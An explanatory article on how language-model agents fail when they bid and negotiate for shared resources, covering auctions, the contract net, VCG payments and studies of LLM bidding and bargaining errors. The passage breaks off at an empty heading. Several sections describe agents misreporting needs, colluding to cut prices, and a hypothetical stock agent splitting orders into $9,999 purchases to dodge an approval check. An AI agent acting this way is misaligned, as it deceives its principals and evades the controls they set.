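# How language-model agents fail when they bid and negotiate for shared resources

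## What happens when agents bid or negotiate for resources, and what can go wrong?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model takes several steps towards a goal, usually with access to tools such as a browser, a payment account or other software. It acts for a principal, which may be a person, a firm or a component of a larger system. When several agents share a limited supply of computing time, bandwidth, electricity or goods, or have work to divide, an allocation specifies how much each agent gets or which tasks it does. A mechanism is the set of rules that turns bids or reports into an allocation and payments. Engineers and economists have designed mechanisms for decades, some for programs with a single owner and some for traders with competing interests, and language-model agents are now starting to be used in both settings.

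Groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare in early 2025, when *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed their potential dangers. The survey named asset trading as a present use and expected energy management and transport networks to follow. Agents could also allocate computing time. Loading a model the size of Llama 3 70B takes about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory, and few principals want to own enough hardware for their busiest hour. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a scheme in which an agent compares the cost of running a subtask itself with the cost of handing it to another agent. Costs fell by an average of 41.8 percent in 239 simulation runs and by 20.3 percent over 240 real tasks with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the real tasks, the agents sometimes chose at random instead of following the decision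 rule, and without this random exploration the saving was only 1.9 percent.

If one person owned every task and knew what each was worth, allocating resources would only require computation, though often a lot of it. Allocation is harder when agents serve different principals and each agent alone knows what the resource is worth to its own principal. An agent may then gain by misreporting, which means stating a need, cost, capacity or reliability that differs from what it believes.

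Suppose a machine has one block of computing time free tonight. The block is worth 90 to agent A's principal, 65 to B's and 40 to C's, and running the machine costs its owner nothing extra. Surplus is the total value an allocation creates, minus its costs, regardless of who receives it. Here it is 90 if A gets the block, 65 if B does, 40 if C does, and zero if the machine stays idle. Payments change who gets the surplus but not its size. If A pays the owner 65, A's principal keeps 25 and the owner gets 65; if A pays 10, the split is 80 and 10.

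### Alternating offers

Suppose first that B already holds the block and A wants to buy it. Any price between 65 and 90 leaves both better off than no sale, so they have a gain of 25 to divide and need a way to agree on a price. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses a very simple form of haggling, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie until one accepts the other's proposal.

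Neither player has a reason to settle unless delay reduces what they can get. Suppose each round of delay shrinks the pie to a fraction *d* of what it was, and let *x* be the share a proposer can secure. A player who rejects an offer becomes the proposer one round later and secures *x* then, which is worth *dx* now. The current proposer therefore has to offer *dx* and no more. It keeps 1 − *dx*, which must equal *x*, so *x* = 1/(1 + *d*). With *d* = 0.9, the proposer keeps about 53 percent. If A makes the opening offer, it concedes 47 percent of the 25 by naming a price of about 76.8, and B accepts at once.

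As *d* approaches 1, the division approaches an even split. A more patient player gets a larger share. If A's fraction is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, A's opening share rises to about 71 percent. Rubinstein also proved that when players lose a fixed sum each round, the opening proposer takes the whole pie if it loses less per round than its opponent.

In this theory, players always agree in the first round, but that depends on each knowing the other's value and patience. Without that knowledge, A may open at 60, which B has to refuse, and B may hold out for 95, believing A can afford it. Real negotiators, human or artificial, nearly always bargain without it.

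### The contract net

Haggling in pairs is slow when there are many possible partners. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) proposed a procedure for networks of processors that is still a standard reference for sharing tasks among programs. A node that has a task to hand out acts as the manager and announces the task. Nodes that could do it send bids, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder it judges most suitable. The winner, called the contractor, executes the task and reports back. A contractor can also become a manager by splitting its task and announcing the pieces.

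Smith's example is a simulated network of sensors that builds a map of vehicle traffic. Node 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it broadcasts an announcement with four entries: who may bid (nodes in area A that have sensors), a short description of the task, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. Node 42 replies with its position and a list of three sensors, and node 25 awards it a contract that names two of them. A manager such as node 25 may award the contract as soon as it receives a satisfactory bid. In Smith's account, a late bid does little harm because at worst the manager chooses a less suitable contractor.

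This exchange involves no prices. A bid describes what a node can do, and the manager accepts the description as true because Smith designed the protocol for nodes that cooperate on a common problem. A contractor with its own principal can overstate its abilities to win work, or bid on everything and carry out only the contracts that turn out to pay best. Later versions of the protocol address the second problem with a cancellation penalty that the parties set in advance.

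Agents' descriptions of themselves are even harder to trust when the agents are language models. A node either has a sensor or does not, but a language model often has a skill only to some degree, and whether it succeeds on a given attempt is partly chance. Bhatt and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to judge bids and fulfil contracts. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (April 2025) lets agents advertise their abilities in machine-readable "Agent Cards", but it does not itself solve the problem of verifying that an agent has done its task. In the example of the computing block, a contract net would have the owner announce the block and the three agents describe their jobs, and nothing would stop C from describing its job as the most urgent.

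### Auctions, and a price that rewards honesty

An auction attaches a payment to the claim, and how an agent should bid depends heavily on how that payment is set. If the highest bidder pays its own bid, A gains nothing by bidding 90, because it would pay the full 90. It should bid a little over 65, but it doesn't know that B's value is 65, so it has to guess, and if it guesses too low, B wins the block.

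In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If agent A bids 90 and the next-highest bid is 65, A wins and pays 65. A's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does, so A should bid exactly what the resource is worth to it.

- If *v* is greater than *p*, winning brings a gain of *v* − *p*. A bid of *v* secures it. A higher bid secures the same gain, and a bid below *p* throws it away.
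- If *v* is less than *p*, winning would mean a loss of *p* − *v*. A bid of *v* avoids it, and only a bid above *p* would incur it.

So whatever the others do, no bid does better than *v*. A mechanism like this one, in which no agent gains by misreporting what it privately knows, is called truthful. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own value, can pay any price up to that value, and acts alone. It also shows only what an agent should bid, and a language model may well bid something else.

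The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, extends the idea to many items and to bundles. It picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays the loss its presence causes the others. With one block, this is the second-price auction again. Without A, the others would have had 65 instead of nothing, so A pays 65. If there are two identical blocks and each agent needs one, A and B win. Each displaces C, so each pays 40.

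Suppose A needs both blocks and values the pair at 90 but a single block at nothing, while B and C need one block each and value it at 65 and 40. B and C win under the rule because their combined value is 105. Without B, the blocks would go to A, for a value of 90. With B, the other agents get only C's 40, so B pays the difference, 50. Likewise, C pays 90 − 65 = 25. Neither B nor C could do better by changing its report alone, but if both report 90, each appears to cause the other agents no loss, and both get their blocks free. Bhatt and colleagues list this vulnerability to collusion among the rule's weaknesses, along with the fact that payments need not balance.

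The sale from B to A shows the imbalance most clearly. A truthful and efficient rule of the VCG kind would charge A 65 (B's value) and pay B 90 (A's value), so someone else would have to supply the missing 25. By the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, no mechanism for two-party trade with private values can in general be efficient and truthful, leave both sides willing to take part, and cover its own payments. Designers have to decide which of these properties to give up. One double auction, for example, keeps truthful bidding and a balanced budget by sacrificing a worthwhile trade.

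### Four changes to the example

In a second-price auction for the single block, A wins at a price of 65 if all the agents bid honestly. The table compares this result with several departures from it.

| Change | Who gets the block | Price | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 65 | 90 |
| A may spend only 60 but bids 90; the owner strikes out the bid | B | 40 | 65 |
| Nobody commits before the time has passed | Nobody | none | 0 |
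| C bids 80 | A | 80 | 90 |
| C bids 100 | C | 90 | 40 |
| B agrees to stay out | A | 40 | 90 |

The budget case breaks one of the assumptions in the proof. If A's principal has authorised only 60, A's best bid is 60. B then wins and pays 60, and surplus drops to 65. The budget causes this drop, and better bidding can't prevent it. Bidding 90 would be worse, because A would win at a price of 65 and be unable to pay. The owner would then have to cancel A's bid and sell to B for 40, which is 20 less than if A had bid 60, or would make no sale at all if the problem were discovered too late.

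Lack of commitment does the most damage here, even if no agent says anything false. Suppose the three agents negotiate with the owner in free conversation and no offer is binding. A signals interest at 50 and waits, B hints that it might go to 60, the owner waits for a higher offer, and the night passes without a deal. The unused computing time is then lost. Agents can also waste a resource by making many commitments and honouring few of them. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest.

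The payment removes C's incentive to exaggerate. A bid of 80 gains C nothing and raises A's payment to the owner by 15. A bid of 100 wins the block, but at a price of 90 for something worth 40, so C's principal loses 50. If a scheduler instead gives the block free to whichever agent reports the greatest need, C can report 100 and gain 40, while surplus falls by 50. A and B then have reason to exaggerate too, and after a few rounds the reports carry no information about need.

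When B stays out, the block still goes to A and surplus is still 90. The owner receives 25 less, and A can share the difference with B. B also has no reason to break the agreement, since a bid of 65 would lose to A's 90 anyway. A test that looked only at whether the block went to the agent that valued it most would find nothing wrong. (How readily agents arrive at such arrangements depends on matters such as repeated contact and whether they can watch one another's bids.)

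### Miscoordination, conflict, collusion and plain error

Hammond and colleagues classify failures among agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how much the agents' objectives overlap. In miscoordination, agents share an objective but fail to act compatibly. In conflict, their objectives differ and they fail to cooperate even though all could have gained. In collusion, agents cooperate when people wanted them to compete.

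The survey defines miscoordination as a failure between agents that prefer the same outcomes, like members of a team, which excludes two agents competing for the same prize. It also allows the term for cases where common interest dominates, such as two cars sharing a road. The survey reports an experiment on such a case, in which one copy of GPT-3.5 was trained on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which send drivers to the right, and another on Indian rules, which send them to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 failures for copies without this training. The experimenters built in the conflict, so the result doesn't estimate how often agents would clash in practice, but it does show that two agents can fail jointly even when each follows sound rules. Two agents working for one firm would fail in the same way if a job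 needed graphics processors and storage at the same time, and one agent booked the processors for Monday while the other booked the storage for Tuesday.

The survey defines conflict as any outcome, among agents with partly different aims, that falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Hostility isn't required. The idle machine is an example, because A could have bought the block at 65, which would have benefited A and the owner without hurting B or C. C's capture of the free block counts as conflict only if the agents can pay one another, since A could then buy the block from C at any price between 40 and 90 and both would gain. If they can't, every other allocation leaves C worse off, so the outcome isn't conflict under this definition, even though the total surplus is 50 lower than it would be if A had the block.

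Agents can conflict even when they have the same owner. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical retailer with one agent that must keep products in stock and another that must limit the cash tied up in inventory. The stock agent marks all its orders as critical. The cash agent then requires approval for orders above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the firm loses its bulk discounts.

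Definitions of collusion vary. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the usual definition, which is a coordinated departure from rules or norms that benefits the participants at the expense of others. Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they only observe and match one another's moves. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for AI systems, which can communicate in very different ways from humans. They also note that it is hard to attribute any intention to collude to simple trading algorithms.

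The paper that proposes this division predicts that miscoordination will become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. It does not predict the same improvement for conflict and collusion, where the agents' aims are at odds with the outcome people want, so more capable agents may produce worse results.

All three categories assume that agents pursue their objectives competently. The survey makes this assumption explicit and covers failures caused by incompetence or vulnerability separately, under its risk factors. For bidding and negotiation, these errors of execution need their own category. In guidance on agents within one organisation, Reid and colleagues give the example of a forecasting agent that reads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then places rush orders for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory,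 and a logistics agent books the lorries, because none of them questions a figure supplied by another agent. The case is hypothetical, but the same mechanism applies directly to auctions. If B misplaces a decimal point and bids 650, it wins the block, pays 90 for something worth 65, and surplus falls by 25. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistake on the same input, so the other bids provide no check on the faulty one.

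An owner who receives a bid of 100 from C cannot tell from the number whether C misread its instructions, exaggerated on purpose, or agreed with another bidder to push up A's price. These problems have different remedies. A payment rule can make exaggeration unprofitable, but it doesn't help an agent that misreads its own budget. A spending limit in the bidding software would catch that mistake but would still allow a collusive bid within the limit.

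## What mistakes do agents make when they state a bid or an offer?

Suppose the owner of the computing block holds a sealed second-price auction and asks each agent for one number. Agent A, whose principal values the block at 90, can make any of three mistakes. It can describe how useful the block would be without giving a number. It can bid 90 when its principal has authorised only 60. Or, if its principal has set no limit, it can bid 60 because it wrongly assumes that the winner pays its own bid. It then loses to B's bid of 65, when a bid of 90 would have won the block for 65 and gained its principal 25.

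The owner's software can detect the missing number as soon as the reply arrives, and it can reject the bid of 90 if it has A's limit. But it can't detect from the bid alone that 60 is a mistake, because 60 would be the right bid for a principal who valued the block at 60. To catch this mistake, the software would need A's principal's valuation of the block, and with that it could place the bid itself.

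### Output that the system cannot accept

Recent models rarely get the format wrong. In *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026), seven language models played a card game in which they had to state every bid and offer as structured text with exact amounts. Fewer than 1 percent of each model's replies were invalid or incomplete, and the software responded to these by sending back the error and asking once more. Such a check can also reject a negative price or a request for more blocks than exist, but it can't detect a possible number that the model didn't intend, such as one with a misplaced decimal point.

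Late replies are harder to repair. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated freight market in which shippers and carriers bargain over prices in pairs, and a matching procedure then chooses which agreed deals go ahead. The study tested nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on a single workstation. One of the largest, deepseek-r1:70b, found a partner in only 2.5 percent of negotiations because its replies ran into a 90-second limit. The model needed more memory than the graphics card had, so part of it ran from slower memory. The low rate therefore reflects the workstation and the time limit, and is weak evidence of how well the model negotiates. Software can easily detect a timeout, but that doesn't supply the missing offer, so a system of this kind needs a fallback, such as a simple rule that bids in the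 agent's place.

An agent can also give the right answer in the wrong form. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran auctions in which the price rises in steps and each bidder must reply at every step to say whether it stays or leaves. In their 2026 revision, GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from August 2025, stated the best strategy but never went through the steps, so the experiment recorded no bids from it in this format.

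### Bids that break a rule or a budget

In the freight market, every price has to lie within a set range. A carrier may never ask for more than it asked for before, and a shipper may never offer less. A single offer that breaks either rule ends that negotiation without a deal, as if the agent had walked out. A few lines of code can prevent this. Two of the conventional programs in the tournament, which learned to negotiate from examples, move any price outside the range to the nearest legal one before they send it.

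The language models lost 32 of 36 statistical comparisons with the two strongest of these programs and won none. The first program fits a line through the other side's past offers to predict the next one, then searches for the price with the best expected result. The second learned by imitating the first. On the shipper side, the best language model, llama3.3:70b, earned the highest average profit of the twelve participants, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

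Müller and Müller left the budget check out of their game so that overspending would show up in the records. Four players collect sets of four animal cards. On its turn, a player either auctions a card or challenges another player for one with a face-down offer of money. The other player can accept the offer unseen or make a counter-offer, in which case the higher amount wins. A player who bids more than it holds has to reveal its money, and the auction starts again. Language models played only against one another in 70 of the 242 games. In the other 172, a single model played against three hand-written programs.

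Gemini 3 Flash and the hand-written programs never bid more than they had. The other six models overbid in 0.35 percent (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) to 1.2 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) of auctions. Checking each bid against the player's balance would have caught every case. The rates are low, but without that check an agent that bids thousands of times a day would still overspend regularly. Buyer agents that bargain in free conversation also exceed their budgets.

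### Legal bids that lose money

Other costly moves in Cattle Trade were legal. In one auction, DeepSeek v3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. It may have mistaken its own last bid for a rival's. Software could warn a bidder that it already leads, but it shouldn't always block the raise, because a higher bid can discourage the auctioneer from keeping the card, which requires paying the leading bidder the amount of its bid. Raises of the bidder's own leading bid made up 75 percent of DeepSeek's bids, 5 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 59 to 67 percent of the hand-written programs'. The programs made these raises partly because an auction ends only when everybody passes in the same round. Müller and Müller therefore do not treat the rate as a measure of error.

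An agent can also make a mistake by challenging another player when it has no money. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite spent all its money and then challenged another player for a goose with an offer worth nothing, which the opponent beat with 10 coins. A rule against empty offers would have prevented this, but it would also have prevented good bluffs. Gemini 3 Flash made empty offers to opponents who had no money to counter with, and offered 500 coins or more to rich opponents when the animal was valuable.

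These differences add up over a game of 50 to 60 turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's bids averaged about two and a half times the points value of the complete set, and it scored 0.23 points per coin spent, compared with 1.77 for Gemini 3 Flash. One of the hand-written programs, TrackerAgent, remembers every card and payment it has seen, estimates how much money its rivals have left, and bids just above that. It ranked above six of the seven models. A second program, which simply tries to complete sets, ranked above five. In games between one model and three programs, equally strong players would each win 25 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash won 68 percent of these games and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 50 percent, but four other models won between 0 and 14 percent.

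Müller and Müller ran inexpensive models at low reasoning effort, so the ranking doesn't show that simple programs would beat the strongest models. The programs also received exact data, while the models had to work out the state of the game from text, which may explain some of the mistakes. Either way, an agent's principal could have a program track the money and let the model decide what to pursue.

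### A choice that a calculator can check

In a long game it is hard to say which bid was wrong, or why. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) reduces bidding to a single choice with a known answer. The bidder sees the item's value to it and a menu of five or seven bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. If it wins, it pays what it bid. The best bid has the highest expected profit, which is the chance of winning multiplied by the difference between the value and the bid. For an item worth 100, a bid of 60 that wins half the time has an expected profit of 20, while a bid of 90 that wins 95 percent of the time has one of 9.50.

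The experiment tested six open reasoning models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 216 menus based on eBay closing prices. When the models had exactly 768 tokens (word fragments) to reason with, their wrong choices cost 7 to 17 percent of the profit that bids computed with a calculator would have earned. The loss was $15,000 to $36,000 per 1,000 decisions for these goods, which included games consoles and Cartier watches.

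Poor arithmetic explained little of the loss. For five of the six models, it accounted for at most 5 percent, or 17 percent on a deliberately pessimistic count. More often, a model wrote down the correct profit for the best option and then chose another one. The wrong choices tended towards the highest bid on the menu, which is the most likely to win. For DeepSeek-8B and the three Qwen models, the highest bid made up 40 to 48 percent of wrong answers, while random mistakes would have produced about 18 percent. Khaleti and colleagues shuffled the menus, so the order of the options can't explain this. When the winner pays its own bid, the seller profits from this mistake. It would do little harm in a second-price auction, because every bid on the menu was below the item's value and the winner would not pay its own bid.

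Some of the loss came from how the experimenters ran the models. When Khaleti and colleagues let five of the models stop on their own within 4,096 tokens, the models recovered 91 to 100 percent of the calculator's lead over the same model without reasoning. The additional tokens cost around a cent per decision. With Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the software prompted for an answer before the model had formally ended its reasoning, and the letter the model gave often disagreed with its own conclusion. When the reasoning section was ended first, the model recovered 84 percent of the calculator's lead, up from 42 percent.

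They also tested a check for legal but unprofitable bids. A program compares the profits the model wrote for each option and flags the bid if another option has a higher figure. Replacing every flagged bid with the calculator's choice raised the share of the lead recovered from between 42 and 85 percent to between 84 and 100 percent. The program needs only the model's written calculation to flag a bid. It would miss an agent that misjudged the item's value at the start and then reasoned consistently from that value. Nobody has tested whether larger models also lean towards the highest bid.

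### Pricing when nobody supplies the odds

Real bidders seldom know their chances of winning. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 11 much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as merchants who have to discover what customers want. In each round, the agent offers 24 customers a product and a price, competing against three programs that adjust their own prices. The rules forbid prices below cost, so the agent can't lose money on a sale.

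An agent that avoids selling at a loss can still earn far too little. The most profitable agent, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort, made $2,976 over about 79 rounds, less than a third of what a merchant with perfect hindsight could have earned. Agents lost some sales they could have won at a profit, and they priced others well below what the customer would have accepted. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 78 percent of its auctions and Opus 4.6 won 68 percent, but Gemini earned less in total ($2,614) because it charged too little. A minimum price prevents sales at a loss but doesn't help an agent judge how much more a customer would pay.

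More reasoning helped a lot. GPT-5.4 earned $266 with reasoning switched off and $1,936 at high effort. At high effort it missed fewer sales but underpriced more of those it won. Thompson sampling, a simple statistical rule that tries options in proportion to how promising they look, earned $1,426, more than nine of the 21 combinations of model and reasoning setting did. Ahmed and colleagues also changed half the customers' preferences partway through without telling the agents. GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 had improved fastest before the change, but afterwards their win rates fell by 19 percentage points on average and didn't recover.

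### How the mistakes compare with people's

Economists have run laboratory auctions with paid volunteers for decades, so they have a good record of how people bid. Shah and colleagues gave five language models the same kind of task. Three copies of one model bid against one another in a single auction, each with its own information about the item's value and an instruction to maximise expected profit. The seven auction formats differed in the payment rule, how bidders submitted bids, and what they knew about the item.

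When each bidder knows what the item is worth to it, the best bid in theory can be calculated exactly. In a second-price auction, it equals the bidder's value. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, it is lower. Suppose three bidders in a first-price auction have values spread evenly from zero upwards, and two of them bid two-thirds of their values. If the third bids *b*, it beats both with a probability proportional to *b*², as long as *b* is no higher than the rivals' maximum bid. If its value is *v*, its expected profit is proportional to (*v* − *b*)*b*², which is largest when *b* is two-thirds of *v*. Bidding two-thirds of its value is therefore a bidder's best reply when both rivals do the same, so this is the theoretical bid for all three.

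The table gives the average distance from the recommended bid, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. The two common-value rows instead use a measure based on profits, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Format | People | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 38.2 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 0.1 |
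| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 54.9 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| Second-price, correlated private values | 9.3 | 53.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 53.7 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 54.1 | 30.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 32.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 | 27.2 | 14.8 |

The human figures are less certain than they look. Older studies rarely published individual bids, so Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from summary statistics.

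Similar averages can also hide opposite mistakes. In first-price auctions, people and the three large older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) mostly bid too much. In second-price auctions with private values, about 92 percent of people's errors were bids above the value, while 81 percent of GPT-4o's errors and all of Gemini's were bids below it. Of the three models, only Claude 3.5 Haiku erred mostly by bidding above the value, as people did. Bidders risk paying more than the item is worth when they bid above its value, and losing an item they should have won when they bid below it.

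GPT-5-mini made almost no errors with private values but did much worse in common-value auctions. In these auctions the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a noisy estimate of that worth. The highest estimate is usually too high, so a bidder that treats its own estimate as accurate tends to win when it has overestimated and then lose money, which economists call the winner's curse. An agent bidding for a dataset whose resale price nobody knows yet would face the same problem. GPT-5-mini deviated by 30 percent in the first-price version and 15 percent in the second-price version, which is less than people but far from correct. The near-perfect results with private values come from this one model, the only reasoning model in the comparison.

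Shah and colleagues ranked five private-value auction formats by how far bidders strayed from the recommended bid. GPT-4o's ranking matched the human ranking on eight of the ten pairs of formats. For example, both GPT-4o and people strayed further in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions, and further with sealed bids than with a rising price. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced similar rankings on the four formats for which they had enough data. In a simulated marketplace modelled on eBay, the winner placed its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed closing time, but in only 2 of 30 when late bids extended the auction. People showed the same contrast between eBay and Amazon's early auction site.

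A designer could use such rankings to decide which formats to test on people first. The rankings don't predict revenue, which depends on the size and direction of the errors. In a second-price auction, people's overbidding pushes the price up, while the models' underbidding pushes it down. The rankings also don't hold for every language model. GPT-5-mini made too few errors with private values to rank the formats, and the order of difficulty was reversed for Llama-3-8B. In a market where agents trade on their own account, the match with people matters less than how much each model gets wrong, which varied enormously.

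### Why a rising price is easier than a sealed bid

An ascending clock auction starts the price at zero and raises it in steps. At each step, a bidder either stays or leaves for good, and the last remaining bidder pays the price at which the second-to-last bidder left. The winner and the price are the same as in a second-price auction where everyone bids truthfully, apart from rounding to the step size.

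However, the right move is much easier to see. Suppose the clock stands at 50 and the block is worth 90 to A. If A leaves, it gets nothing. If it stays and plans to leave at 90, at worst it gets nothing, and it may win at a profit. Once the price is above 90, staying can bring only a loss or nothing, so A should leave. At every step, the worst result of the right move is at least as good as the best result of the wrong one. Economists call a mechanism with this property obviously strategy-proof.

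A sealed second-price bid doesn't have this property. The worst result of bidding 90, in which A gets nothing, is worse than the best result of bidding 70, in which the others bid zero and A gains the full 90. To see that 90 is still the better bid, A has to compare the two bids against every possible rival bid and notice that their results differ only when the highest rival bid lies between 70 and 90.

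Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, compared sealed-bid and clock auctions with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Three bidders had values between $0 and $49. With sealed bids, all four models bid too little on average, by between $0.50 (Claude) and $5.30 (Gemma). With the clock, the average shortfall fell from $5.30 to $0.30 for Gemma and from $3.30 to $0.50 for GPT-4o, but only from $1.60 to $1.20 for Gemini. The bidders couldn't see when rivals dropped out, so the clock improved their bids without giving them any new information about the item.

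The models wrote short plans before bidding, and these suggest where the sealed bids went wrong. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit margin. That would be sensible if winners paid their own bids, but in a second-price auction it only risks losing the item.

A clock auction needs many replies from each bidder, while a sealed auction needs only one, so a clock leaves more room for formatting errors. GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly when it had to state a single number, but some of its clock bids were missing. Shah and colleagues tried to get the clock's benefits without the extra steps by telling sealed bidders to think of their bid as the price at which they would leave a rising clock. This was less dependable than running a clock, since average deviation fell from 11.8 to 6.2 percent for GPT-4o and from 8.1 to 7.1 percent for Claude, but rose from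 5.0 to 9.3 percent for Gemini.

Breaking a decision into steps did not clearly help in a second setting, where Zhu and colleagues had agents act as students and rank four schools. The matching rule makes an honest ranking the best choice, but on average the models put between 1 and 8 percent of school pairs in the wrong order. In a simpler version, the system asked students one at a time whether a particular school was their favourite among those left. GPT-4o and Gemini made no mistakes, but Claude got 16 of 194 decisions wrong. Error rates for rankings and single decisions aren't directly comparable, so the results don't show which version works better.

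### Explaining the rule in the prompt

An operator whose system has to keep sealed bids can still change how the prompt explains them. Zhu and colleagues tested twenty such changes. One prompt, called the payoff tree, described the two possible outcomes: the winner pays the second-highest bid and a loser pays nothing, so an agent's own bid decides only whether it wins. This cut the average distance between bid and value from $3.20 to $1.29. A shorter prompt, containing only the point that the bid determines whether the agent wins and not what it pays, cut the distance to $1.95. In the school setting, telling agents that a rejection only sends the application on to the next choice reduced the share of misordered pairs from 4.2 to 0.2 percent.

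Prompts that asked for more thought without supplying the key fact did not help. Telling the agent to consider the worst case for each bid had no detectable effect on bids overall, although the share of plans that mentioned worst cases rose from 2 to 43 percent. Telling it to think about what the other bidders would do made bids worse, raising the average distance from $3.16 to $3.93. This is a distraction in a second-price auction, because the best bid doesn't depend on what the others do. Telling the agent to be risk-averse raised the distance to $4.71.

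The evidence that the two auction prompts help is moderate. Each effect is statistically significant on its own, but neither is quite significant after correcting for the number of prompts in the experiment.

An operator can't judge these prompts by reading the agents' explanations. None of the 600 plans written after the shorter prompt included the fact that had improved the bids. The plans are still useful for predicting a particular bid, because when a plan included an amount, the agent almost always bid it. But Khaleti and colleagues' small models often didn't choose the option that came out best in their own calculations. Those models had to choose after hundreds of tokens of arithmetic, which the experiment sometimes cut short, whereas the auction plans were about 70 words long and often contained the bid itself.

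Zhu and colleagues chose their four models because they still made enough mistakes to study. Newer versions have since replaced all four. More capable models already bid close to their true values, so the prompts had little to correct. A line of explanation is therefore most useful to a principal who runs a small or old model to save money. It is less likely to help with a common-value item or an unfamiliar customer, because the right bid then depends on estimates that a description of the rules can't supply.

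## Why do negotiations between agents stall or end in poor deals?

Agent B can sell agent A the computing block, which is worth 65 to B's principal and 90 to A's, but the negotiation can fail in several ways. The agents may never agree, or they may agree only at three in the morning, when half the night has gone. They may agree in time but on a wasteful contract, such as one that sells A half the block when it could use all of it. They may also agree on a price that harms one side. At 95, A's principal loses 5 and B's gains 30. Total surplus is still as high as it can be, so measuring it would not reveal A's mistake.

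Sometimes the right result is no deal. If A is allowed to spend only 60, no price suits both principals, and the agents should find that out quickly and stop.

### Agreements that come too late

When a profitable deal exists, agents usually find one. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The prompts contained the profit formulas, the odds of each level of demand and the cost of delay, but no advice on what to offer. The agents agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations and captured 95.4 percent of the largest possible surplus, not counting the cost of delay.

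However, the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory. The theoretical figure comes from the game's equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's and each draws the right conclusions from the offers it sees. Some delay occurs even in equilibrium because the seller doesn't know the demand. The agents lost 21 to 34 percent of the largest possible surplus through delay, depending on how patient the two sides were described as being in the prompts.

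A few rounds of delay can wipe out much of the gain from a deal. Suppose, as in Rubinstein's model, that each round of delay leaves a fraction *d* of the surplus, so an agreement in round *n* is worth *d*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times what it would have been worth in round 1. With *d* = 0.9, the gain of 25 from selling the block shrinks to 22.50 in round 2 and 20.25 in round 3, a loss of 19 percent. With *d* = 0.8, only 16 is left in round 3, a loss of 36 percent. Holding out for a better price rarely makes up for this. If A turns down an even split in round 1, which would give it 12.50, it needs about 62 percent of the remaining 20.25 in round 3 to do as well.

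Whether a real firm would lose this much depends on how much value each round of delay destroys. Two programs can exchange several offers in minutes, and Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test rather than an estimate of firms' losses from waiting. Extra rounds can also improve the contract. The flagship models took longer than the weakest tier (3.25 rounds compared with 2.75), but they captured 98.9 percent of the possible surplus before discounting for delay, compared with 91.0 percent. Going by these averages, the extra half-round is worthwhile unless each round destroys more than about 15 percent of the surplus. That may well happen with a block of computing time that expires overnight, but is unlikely with an annual supply contract.

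A principal can also choose how patient its agent acts. In Rubinstein's model, players who really are more patient win a larger share. A language model's patience can be set in the prompt, and may not match how much the principal actually loses from delay. This setting explained 90 percent of the variation in surplus shares that the experiment deliberately produced. The best setting differed by role and by model. Principals on both sides may be tempted to claim that they can wait forever, and negotiations did take longer when Liang and Xu removed the penalty for delay from the prompts.

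### Deals that harm one principal

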